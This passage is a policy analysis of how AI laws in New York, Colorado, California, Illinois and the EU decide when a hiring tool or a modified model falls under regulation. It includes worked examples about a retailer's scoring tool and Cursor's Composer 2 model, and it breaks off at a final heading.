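Local Law 144 covers tools that produce a simplified output, such as a score or ranking, for hiring or promotion. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists the employer's main duties as commissioning an independent bias audit every year, publishing it, and notifying candidates. The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and ethnic groups.

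The phrase "substantially assist" could have covered almost any score that a recruiter takes seriously. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection narrowed it in rules adopted in 2023. Under these rules, the law applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including a person's.

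The retailer's tool falls within the law because the score alone determines whose application the recruiter opens. But an employer can escape the weight test with a very small change in weighting. The law applies if the AI score counts for 34 percent and two other criteria for 33 percent each, but not if each counts for a third.

A criterion's nominal weight is also a poor measure of its influence. Suppose the retailer ranks applicants by a total that is half AI score and half experience score. The AI scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 points, while the experience scores have a standard deviation of only 2, because most applicants have similar backgrounds. If the two scores are unrelated, the variance of the total is 0.25 × 400 + 0.25 × 4 = 101, and the AI score accounts for 100 of it. The AI score therefore determines almost the whole ranking, despite the equal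 weights.

The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) include an example of proper disclosure in which an employer weights a machine's score equally with its interviewers' scores. The employer would have to explain the machine's role to a candidate it rejects, whereas New York's weight test would not cover the tool.

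Very few New York employers have published audits or notices. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for them, as a job applicant might. The students found 13 notices and 18 audit reports, which means they found audits for fewer than 5 percent of the employers.

This does not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may use no such tool, and others may use one but give its output too little weight for the law to apply. Notices can also go into job advertisements or letters, where a search of websites would miss them. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and need not publish or file that conclusion. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the law doesn't cover an employer or the employer is breaking it.

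The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit found enforcement "ineffective", citing problems with complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the auditors checked 32 companies and found 17 potential breaches that the city had missed, while the city had found one. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

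The fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so a year of 250 working days could cost between $125,000 and $374,000. If an audit and its paperwork cost $20,000 (an invented figure), the formula from the start of this report implies that, with the $125,000 fine, ignoring the law pays when the chance of a penalty is below about 14 percent. The city found roughly 6 percent of the potential breaches in the Comptroller's sample of 32 companies, which are a tiny share of New York's employers. Because the city can only fine employers it finds, a duty to record why a tool falls outside the law would help more than a larger fine.

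### Colorado's second attempt

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), an AI output was a "substantial factor" if it assisted in an important decision and could change the outcome. This was a low threshold despite the name, since almost any score a recruiter sees could do that. The legislature replaced the act before it applied to anyone. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the new law also drops many procedural duties, including impact assessments.

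Under the new wording in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the output must be more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Proving that a score affected an outcome is harder than proving that it could have, so an article in the National Law Review describes the threshold as higher than the old one. CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, still considers it much lower than California's and asked the state to tighten it.

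The Attorney General must adopt rules on parts of the act by 1 January 2027, and may also clarify what "materially influence" means. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions of this clarification in August. Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its effect is trifling or incidental. Under Standard 2, it can be de minimis if other, independent factors played a "significantly larger role". An employer could argue that a score that tips one close case in ten is de minimis under Standard 2, even though its effect is not trifling. The privacy blog Byte Back (2026) judged that Standard 2 would make it easier to claim that a tool falls outside the act.

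Both versions presume that an output influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker either saw it or saw information it had screened, and the decision was consistent with it. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* gives the example of a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top, which is how the retailer hires.

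An employer can rebut the presumption, but the evidence for doing so differs between the versions. Standard 1 listed a judgment that the decision-maker recorded before seeing the output. Standard 2 relies on an independent review of other substantial information by someone with the authority and knowledge to decide. Under Standard 2, a recruiter could see a score of 31, open the application expecting it to be weak, and find enough weaknesses to justify a rejection. The file would contain an independent review, although the score had probably influenced it.

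The state chose Standard 2 for its interim draft of 6 October and kept the presumption. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) welcomed the choice in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* but objected that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool. The objection has some force. If a tool and a recruiter each make the right yes-or-no decision 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, they agree in 82 percent of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) even though neither influences the other.

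Still, only the employer can know what the recruiter saw and when. It can easily prevent most disputes by hiding the score until the recruiter has written down a view. Dropping the presumption, as the Chamber suggests, would leave the state to prove what a recruiter was thinking. Three consumer and privacy groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), asked the state for stronger rules.

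The timing of the duties reduces the incentive to argue over whether a person or a system made the decision. Employers have to give notice before they use a covered tool, when they cannot yet know whether the recruiter will agree with it. A standing public notice is enough, so it makes sense to post one. Employers have more to gain from avoiding the disclosures owed after each adverse decision, which could number 980 for the retailer.

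Colorado also excludes tools that people use solely to summarize or organize information for human review. The retailer's vendor could replace the score with a paragraph about each applicant. If the paragraph calls someone a "weak communicator", the exclusion probably doesn't apply, because the draft rules count characterizations as inferences. If the paragraph only leaves out the applicant's forklift license, it contains no opinion, but the applicant may lose the job because of the omission.

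A separate exclusion covers general chatbots, but only if a policy prohibits using them for such decisions and nobody intends that use. A recruiter who pastes applications into a chatbot and asks for a ranking does intend it, so the chatbot company's policy would probably not protect the retailer.

### California's human involvement test

California's privacy agency first proposed a rule that also covered technology that would "substantially facilitate" human decisions, according to Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. An article in the National Law Review reports that Governor Gavin Newsom urged caution. The final version covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

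A business "substantially replaces" human decision-making if it uses a system's output to decide without human involvement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision. The regulations apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million. Colorado has no size limit and also covers nonprofits.

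A commenter worried that removing references to AI from the California Privacy Protection Agency's text would let companies claim that their algorithms were AI and therefore exempt. The agency replied that the definition covers any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decisions. Because the definition doesn't mention AI, a company can't avoid it by arguing about whether its algorithm counts as AI.

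The main way to avoid these duties is to have a human review the decision. Another National Law Review article tells organizations that they can use these tools without taking on the duties if humans are involved enough. In Colorado, a rejected applicant can request human review afterwards, as far as commercially reasonable, and the reviewer must not default to the system's output. Human review does not automatically take a tool out of the act, however. In California, human review before the decision removes the duty to tell applicants about the tool, so the people with most reason to question the review may never learn that a tool was used.

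The staff time the retailer needs to avoid coverage depends on how carefully somebody reads the 900 applications. Reading them takes 45 hours at three minutes each and 15 hours at one minute each. The regulations set no minimum reading time. Someone who spent a minute on each application would struggle to show that they had analyzed the other information, but they would have to show this only if somebody asked. Even a covered retailer might not have to let applicants opt out, because California exempts tools that solely assess a candidate's ability to do the job and work without unlawful discrimination.

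### Whether reviewers correct the machine

These exits make sense if a human reviewer catches the system's mistakes. In a 2025 study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made simulated hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair AI, though their own prejudices still had an effect. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

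*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025) tested 528 people on simulated résumé screening. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favored one group, they chose its candidates up to 90 percent of the time. Some followed the advice even though they thought it was poor or unimportant. California's test would probably count many of these people as human involvement if they read the résumés, understood the AI's output and could reject it.

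Better AI tools do not necessarily improve human judgment. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI advice of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged applications less accurately than those with the weaker one. A retailer that upgrades its software might therefore keep its legal exemption while its recruiter contributes less.

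*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found, by contrast, that child welfare staff in one US county were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong. The staff used the scores when deciding which calls to investigate, and a software fault had miscalculated some of them. They also had experience of the work and other information about each family, which online participants usually lack. The finding supports the parts of the Colorado and California tests that require knowledge and other evidence.

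The order of the work also matters. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people relied less on wrong advice when the design made them think for themselves, for example by having them choose before they saw the AI's suggestion. Participants disliked the designs that helped them most. Colorado's Standard 1, which expressly credited a judgment recorded before the output appeared, fits this result better than the version the state adopted for its interim draft.

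In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies expect. Worse, in Green's view, the presence of a human reviewer makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame. Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all, then show evidence that their proposed oversight works.

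*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that lawmakers should specify what role they want a person in the process to play, which may be to correct errors, explain a decision, take responsibility for it or treat the applicant with dignity. A loan officer who never overrules the score might still explain a refusal well. That is a reason to keep the officer, but it doesn't justify exempting the scoring tool from the rules. The exemption also removes notices and appeals, which applicants need most when the reviewer has missed something.

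### The AI Act's exit for minor tasks

The EU AI Act treats AI for recruitment, credit scoring and access to essential public services as high-risk, among other uses. Article 6(3) lets a system leave that category if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. A system qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions:

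1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning application forms into a table.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished letter.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. An example is a check on whether a teacher's grades have drifted.
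4. It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating or indexing the files.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever condition it meets. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. The retailer's scores do that, so its vendor cannot rely on the fourth condition by describing the ranking as preparation for the recruiter's decision. The profiling rule makes the exemption much narrower in hiring and credit than the four conditions alone would.

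The provider assesses its own system, records its reasoning before putting the system on the market, and must give the record to national authorities on request. An authority can fine a provider if it finds that the provider misclassified a system to avoid the duties. This is better than New York's arrangement, where an employer that considers itself outside the law need not write anything down. Yew and colleagues cite several scholars who criticize leaving the assessment to the provider, which has an interest in the outcome.

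The Act as passed in 2024 also requires these providers to register in an EU database. The Commission's proposal for what became the 2026 amendment dropped this requirement, but the Council of the EU restored it in its negotiating position. A regulator can search a database for doubtful claims but has to know that a private file exists before asking for it. Providers should check Article 49 of the amended text before relying on a private record.

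The amendment delays the high-risk duties to December 2027, so providers have little need for the exemption before then. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026, but the Commission missed that date. Guidelines can illustrate the four conditions but cannot remove the profiling rule.

Colorado's 2024 act had similar exceptions for narrow procedural tasks and for detecting patterns, as a redline by the software industry group BSA (2024) shows. The 2026 act keeps an exception for procedural tasks, but only if they generate no prediction or inference about a consumer.

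Yew and colleagues also expect some firms to argue that a system with a "human veneer" is not an AI system, because people partly operate it and it cannot act without them. They compare this with US medical device rules, which some software can avoid if a medical professional reviews its output. The argument seems weak under the AI Act because the Act's definition lists recommendations among the outputs of an AI system, and a recommendation normally leaves the decision to someone else.

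### Therapy in Illinois

Illinois regulates AI in therapy by task. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling and billing, and for supplementary support, such as keeping notes. A therapist who uses AI on recorded or transcribed sessions needs the client's written consent. AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect their emotions or mental states. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation.

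Despite the ban on treatment decisions, AI can generate a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. A busy therapist could approve ten such plans in ten minutes, and the experiments on hiring and lending give little reason to expect that the therapist would catch a bad one. The ban on AI talking to clients is much firmer, because a therapist cannot fix a breach by approving it afterwards and the client can tell whether a person or a machine is speaking.

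Note-taking may be the more important gap, because the therapist decides what to do next partly from the notes, and a system that writes them determines what they leave out. If a client mentions sleeping badly and the notes omit it, the system has changed the information the therapist will use to make a therapeutic decision, even though it has not made that decision itself.

Illinois also has a law on AI in employment, in force since January 2026, that applies whether a person or a system made the decision. Employers may not use AI in hiring if it has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and they must give notice when they use it. The retailer would still have these duties if it added a recruiter.

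### One hiring tool under six wordings

The table applies each wording to the retailer's scoring tool, assuming the retailer meets each rule's size and location requirements.

| Wording | The tool as the retailer uses it | Small change that might take it out |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, "solely automated" | Covered, at least for the 900 unread applicants | A recruiter with real authority considers each application |
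| New York City, "substantially assist or replace" | Covered, because the score alone decides who gets read | Rank by score and experience, with equal weight |
| Colorado 2024, "substantial factor" (repealed) | Would have been covered | None short of keeping the score away from the decision |
| Colorado 2026, "materially influence" | Presumed covered | Read every application and document that other factors mattered much more |
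| California, "substantially replace" | Covered for the 900 | A trained recruiter reviews the score and the application before each rejection |
| EU AI Act, Article 6 (from December 2027) | High-risk, because scoring applicants is profiling | The vendor removes the score and sells a tool that copies qualifications into a table |

The AI Act requires the largest change to the product, but applicants gain the most from it because the score disappears. New York's law is the easiest to avoid, since the retailer only has to change one setting. If experience scores barely vary, almost the same 900 applications then go unread.

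The California and Colorado exits fall between these two, because their value depends on how well the recruiter reads the applications. A retailer could save work by having the recruiter review only the 300 applications just below the cut-off. That might take those 300 rejections outside California's definition, but no person would have decided the other 600 applications.

A retailer could also use AI only to design the scoring formula. Suppose a model studies past hires and proposes points for years in retail and for each language spoken. The recruiter types the formula into a spreadsheet, which ranks the 1,000 applicants without any AI. Colorado excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis and contain no machine learning, so the retailer could argue that its tool is outside the act. California's definition requires only computation, so it would still cover the ranking if nobody reviewed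 the result. New York's covers any computational process "derived from" machine learning, which seems to include the formula, though the recruiter would have to know that it came from a model.

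## Deciding when a modified model is a new model

New York City's hiring law covers a scoring formula that an employer derives from a model. Laws about AI models raise a similar question about derived models, because companies often train an existing model further and release the result under a new name. If the law treats the result as a new model, the company that did the extra training takes on duties of its own. Otherwise the duties stay with the original developer, who may know nothing about the changes.

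### Why laws count training compute

Ideally, laws on powerful models would regulate them by what they can do, but people dispute tests of ability, and nobody can run them until the model exists. Developers have to plan the compute for a large model before they start training it. Compute also roughly indicates ability, because larger training runs have improved models fairly predictably, a pattern researchers call scaling laws.

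The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) estimate training compute for many large language models as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with a billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^23 FLOPs. The estimate may be off by up to 30 percent, so a developer who honestly reports 9.3 × 10^24 FLOPs may have used 1.2 × 10^25.

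The Commission itself calls compute an imperfect proxy. When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI bill in 2024, he questioned whether a threshold should rest on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) quotes legal scholar Sandra Wachter's warning about models designed to stay just under the threshold.

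### The two European lines

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model is normally general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOPs and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This is only an indication, so a model that took 10^24 FLOPs but can only transcribe speech doesn't count, while an unusually versatile model below the threshold does. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites the research group Epoch AI, which counted at least 201 models above the threshold and possibly another 126.

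Providers of general-purpose models have to document them, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs poses systemic risk. Its provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission, and must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and guard against theft. The provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but the duties apply while the Commission considers this. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

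What goes into the total depends on which line is at stake. For the 10^25 line, the European Commission counts essentially everything that adds to a model's abilities:

- the original training of any existing parameters that the developer reuses
- later fine-tuning
- the generation of private synthetic data, including the examples that the developer throws away

For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters. It leaves out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a "teacher" model used in distillation.

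### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act recognizes that modifying someone else's model can create a new one but does not specify when. The Commission asks whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its working measure is whether the modifier used more than one third of the compute that went into the original. By this measure, a software company that adapts a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOPs would become a provider only if it used more than 2 × 10^24 FLOPs on the changes.

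The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model. A fixed compute threshold would catch modest changes to large models and miss drastic changes to small ones. But under the fraction, a company that adds 10^25 FLOPs to a model trained with 5 × 10^25 stays below one third, even though 10^25 is the threshold for presuming that an entire model poses systemic risk. A company that adds 1.1 × 10^23 to a model trained with 3 × 10^23 becomes a provider, although it uses about a ninetieth as much compute as the first company.

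Many developers keep their training compute secret. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses one third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

| Original model | Its training compute | One third of it | Fallback if the figure is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small general-purpose model | 3 × 10^23 | 1 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Large model below the systemic-risk line | 9 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
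| Model with systemic risk | 6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

In all three rows, a modifier is worse off not knowing the original model's training compute. In the second, the fallback threshold is 90 times stricter than the one based on the real figure, so a fine-tuning run using about 0.4 percent of the original compute would cross it. The penalty discourages modifiers from staying ignorant on purpose. It is hard on a small company whose supplier won't disclose the figure, though the company can avoid the fallback by making a reasonable estimate.

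The duties that come with a new model are fairly light if the original was an ordinary one. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the modifier documents only its own changes and the new training data. If the original carries systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the modifier must evaluate it and reduce its risks. A company modifying one of the largest models therefore has much more reason to keep its training compute just under a third of the original's.

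It is not always clear who did the modifying. Many companies fine-tune a model through an online service while the original developer keeps the parameters. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and suggests that control over the parameters may be an important factor. (A separate rule, Article 25, covers changes of role for AI systems.)

### Whether it pays to call a successor an update

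Under the guidelines, developers who continue training their own model never create a new one. A model's life cycle begins with the large pre-training run that gives it its general abilities. Any later changes by the developer, or by others on its behalf, count as work on the same model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, reads the one-third test as applying only to other companies. A developer could use ten times the original compute for further training and still, legally, have the same model.

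Developers of models already subject to the rules gain little from this, because they have to keep their documentation current and add the new compute to the old. If a laboratory trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOPs and adds 3 × 10^24 later, it crosses the 10^25 threshold and has to notify the Commission.

The definition matters more for older models. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this date throughout such a model's life cycle. Suppose two laboratories each released a much better assistant in March 2026, one by continuing to train a model from 2024 and the other by pre-training a new one. The first would have another 17 months to comply, while the second would have to comply at once. According to Mayer Brown, the 2026 amendment left the 2027 date unchanged.

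The guidelines therefore give a developer extra time for building a successor on an old base, even if it calls the result version 5, but not for pre-training a new model and calling it version 4.1. Outsiders can seldom check which case applies, because laboratories rarely disclose which of their releases share a pre-training run, but the Commission can demand the information.

The Commission mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. A laboratory could train a smaller model from scratch on the answers of its 2024 model and claim that it was still developing the same model. The claim looks weak, because the smaller model has its own training run, but the guidelines do not expressly exclude it.

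In any case, the advantage ends in August 2027. This fixed end date is a better design than the rule for older high-risk systems, most of which can stay outside the Act as long as their design does not change significantly.

### Cursor's Composer 2

Cursor makes a code editor in which AI agents write and change software. In March 2026 it released its own model, Composer 2. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) credited the model's improvement to "our first continued pretraining run" but did not say whose model the run had continued. Within two days of the release, Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released for anyone to download. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), users had spotted references to Kimi and pressed Cursor to explain. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its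 new coding model* (2026) quotes co-founder Aman Sanger calling the omission "a miss".

Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, defended Composer 2's originality in a reply quoted by Dataconomy, saying that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the total compute. By that estimate, Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the base model. The European threshold is one third of the base model's compute, so Cursor used about nine times the amount that normally makes a modifier a provider.

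Cursor's reply to its critics is thus also the best evidence that it is a provider under the EU guidelines. A company that wanted the lighter category would have stressed how much it relied on Moonshot. Commercial pride conflicted with legal caution, much as it does when a company advertises a product as AI but tells a regulator that it isn't.

Robinson's figure is rough, and The Decoder reports it as a share of pre-training instead of total compute. Some of Cursor's compute might not count under the narrower definition for models without systemic risk. But the margin is wide, since Cursor would stay above the one-third threshold as long as more than a ninth of its training compute counted.

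The model's abilities changed as well. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which does name Kimi K2.5, reports that Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own coding benchmark, compared with 36.0 for Kimi, and 61.7 on the public Terminal-Bench, compared with 47.3 for Kimi. On another public benchmark, Composer 2 scored 73.7, barely above the 73.0 Moonshot had reported for Kimi.

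Moonshot did not object when Cursor omitted Kimi K2.5's name. Under the model's public license, products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name prominently. Cursor had only about a million daily users, but its revenue may well have exceeded the threshold. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement in which Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described its access, through the hosting company Fireworks AI, as "an authorized commercial partnership". The terms of that partnership may differ from the public license, so the missing name does not show that Cursor broke the license.

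Little is publicly known about Composer's status in the EU. Cursor's launch posts for Composer 2 and its successor do not mention the AI Act, but this is not evidence of a breach. Companies need not announce a model's classification in a product post, and providers give most of their documentation to the authorities only on request. The most useful public document would be the summary of training content that providers must publish.

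Cursor could also argue that Composer is not a general-purpose model. Sanger told Bloomberg that it was trained only on code and "won't be able to write poems". The Commission excludes models that can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, but it also treats code as a kind of text. Composer plans projects, searches the web and answers questions, and it began as a general model, so the argument is far from certain to succeed.

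### How the total passes 10^25

The 10^25 line raises a separate question, because the compute used to train Kimi counts toward Composer's total. Suppose Kimi K2.5 took 4 × 10^24 FLOPs to train. This figure is assumed but plausible. Kimi has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion at a time, and for those 32 billion, the Commission's formula gives 4 × 10^24 FLOPs for training on 21 trillion tokens. The successor, Composer 2.5, uses the same base, and Cursor's *Composer* page attributes 85 percent of its compute to Cursor's own training.

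| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi's share of the total | 25% | 15% |
| Kimi's training (assumed) | 4 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 |
| Cursor's training | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Total | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| Cursor's training as a multiple of the one-third line | 9 | 17 |

On this assumption, both versions of Composer would be above the systemic-risk line, although their base model is well below it. Moonshot would have the ordinary duties and Cursor the heavier ones. Composer 2 would be above the line if its base model took more than 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If the base model took only 2 × 10^24, the total would be 8 × 10^24 and the presumption of systemic risk would not apply, but the compute Cursor added would still be nine times the one-third line.

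Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* named Kimi from the start and announced that Cursor was training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more compute. Cursor (2026) reported in August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. The one-third test will not apply to the larger model, because a model trained from scratch has no earlier developer.

### Four ways under a compute line

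Pistillo and Villalobos examined four techniques that could give a developer a more capable model without crossing a compute threshold. The thresholds they considered were the EU's 10^25 and the 10^26 in a US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated effect | Position in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing model further | Measurable gain from about 14.4% extra compute | Counts toward the total |
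| Model reuse, including distillation | Uses an older model to teach a new one | Up to about 10 times less compute | The teacher's training does not count |
| Expansion | Adds parameters to a trained model and continues training | 20 to 76% less compute | The original training counts, but the saving is not added back |
| Inference | Uses more compute each time the model answers | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer | Does not count |

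They proposed counting fine-tuning toward the threshold once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute. They derived this number from *Chinchilla*, a 2022 DeepMind study of scaling, in which a model's error falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. The results varied by about 1 percent by chance, so a 2 percent improvement is enough to be confident that something changed. That improvement takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, times the original compute, an increase of 14.4 percent.

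This makes the 15 percent line less arbitrary than most, but it marks the smallest change a researcher could detect, while the Commission asks for a significant one. By the same formula, the EU's one third corresponds to a 4 percent improvement (1.333^(−0.15) is about 0.958). Neither number is a good measure of danger, since Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that some methods improve performance drastically with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute.

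Distillation is harder to deal with. If a laboratory trains a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOPs and a student with 5 × 10^24, the student is below the EU threshold even if it is nearly as good. The Commission does count the compute used to generate private training examples, which adds a little to the student's total. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators take account of a saving of up to ten times, which would put this student back at 5 × 10^25. But the savings vary widely. In one set of experiments they cite, distilled models matched others with 60 percent less compute (a saving of 2.5 times), while another model took 50 times less than its teacher. Multiplying every student's compute by ten would therefore cover many modest models and still miss some strong ones.

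Inference does not fit a training threshold, because the same model may be much more capable when it works on a problem for a day than when it answers in a second. Pistillo and Villalobos would count inference anyway. This is difficult because the developer decides how much compute to use for training, but the customer often decides how much to use for each answer. A regulator could instead require tests of the model's abilities to allow it plenty of inference.

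### What reinforcement learning has changed

When Pistillo and Villalobos wrote, fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent as much compute as pre-training. Most fine-tuning probably still does. But companies now also train models with large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. Continued pre-training and reinforcement learning together account for about three quarters of Composer 2's compute and 85 percent of Composer 2.5's.

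These figures cover two models from one company, and the largest laboratories seldom publish such data, but they show how quickly a rule's assumptions can become outdated. In July 2025 the Commission thought that few modifiers would pass the one-third threshold and called its criterion "primarily forward-looking". Eight months later, a maker of code editors had reached nine times that threshold.

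The Commission's definition of a model's life cycle also looks less natural when most of the compute is spent after pre-training. It identifies a model by its large pre-training run, which made sense when that run used nearly all the compute. If a developer spends 85 percent of the compute afterwards, the pre-training run contributes only a small part of the model's capability but still determines which deadline applies.

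Reinforcement learning also makes the compute count less certain, because much of the computation generates attempts and only some of it adjusts the parameters. The attempts should count toward the 10^25 threshold because they add to the model's abilities. For models without systemic risk, a company could argue that generating an attempt does not contribute "directly" to an update. It seems more reasonable to say that it does, since the update could not happen without the attempt, but the Commission could settle the matter in a sentence.

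Another problem is that training can now continue after a product goes on sale. Cursor says it uses customer interactions to release an improved version of Composer several times a day. The guidelines refer to the compute used for "the modification" and do not explain whether successive modifications add up. If each release counted separately, a company could transform a model over a year without reaching the one-third threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning cumulatively, and the Commission should do the same, because the current model differs from the original by the sum of its modifications.

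### How California and New York treat later training

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations therefore exceeds the threshold if its developer adds 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. If Composer 2.5 did take 2.7 × 10^25 operations, a model with ten times more compute would also be well above the threshold. The law's heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

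The California act gives a developer less reason than the EU guidelines do to call a successor an update. The act requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases either a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Calling the release an update therefore doesn't remove the requirement, although the developer can still argue that its modifications were not substantial.

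The act has a gap when companies build on each other's work. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 4 × 10^25. The finished model has taken 1.3 × 10^26 operations, but neither company has used 10^26 itself, so perhaps neither is a frontier developer under the act's wording. Under the EU guidelines, the second company would be a provider, because it added 44 percent to the compute used for the original model.

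California's Senate Bill 53 does not mention distillation. New York's RAISE Act did when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and any model distilled from one of them for more than $5 million. This test depends on ancestry and cost, so it closes the gap for distilled models more neatly than multiplying their compute would, but it could still miss a model distilled from one just below the threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so anyone preparing for its start in January 2027 should check the distillation clause in the amended text.

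California's Senate Bill 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, set a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning. As Pistillo and Villalobos describe it, a company that fine-tuned a covered model would have been responsible for a new model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. For a model trained with just over 10^26 operations, that compute threshold is 30 percent of the original training compute, close to the EU's one third. For a model trained with 10^27, it is 3 percent. The rule also seems to have ignored fine-tuning of models that started below 10^26, so a developer could have trained a model to just under that threshold and then continued training it.

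An earlier draft of the bill avoided this by also covering any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, so developers could not have escaped that test through distillation or better methods. But they would have had to predict performance before training and then defend the prediction, and the legislature dropped the clause.

### Which modifiers a rule should catch

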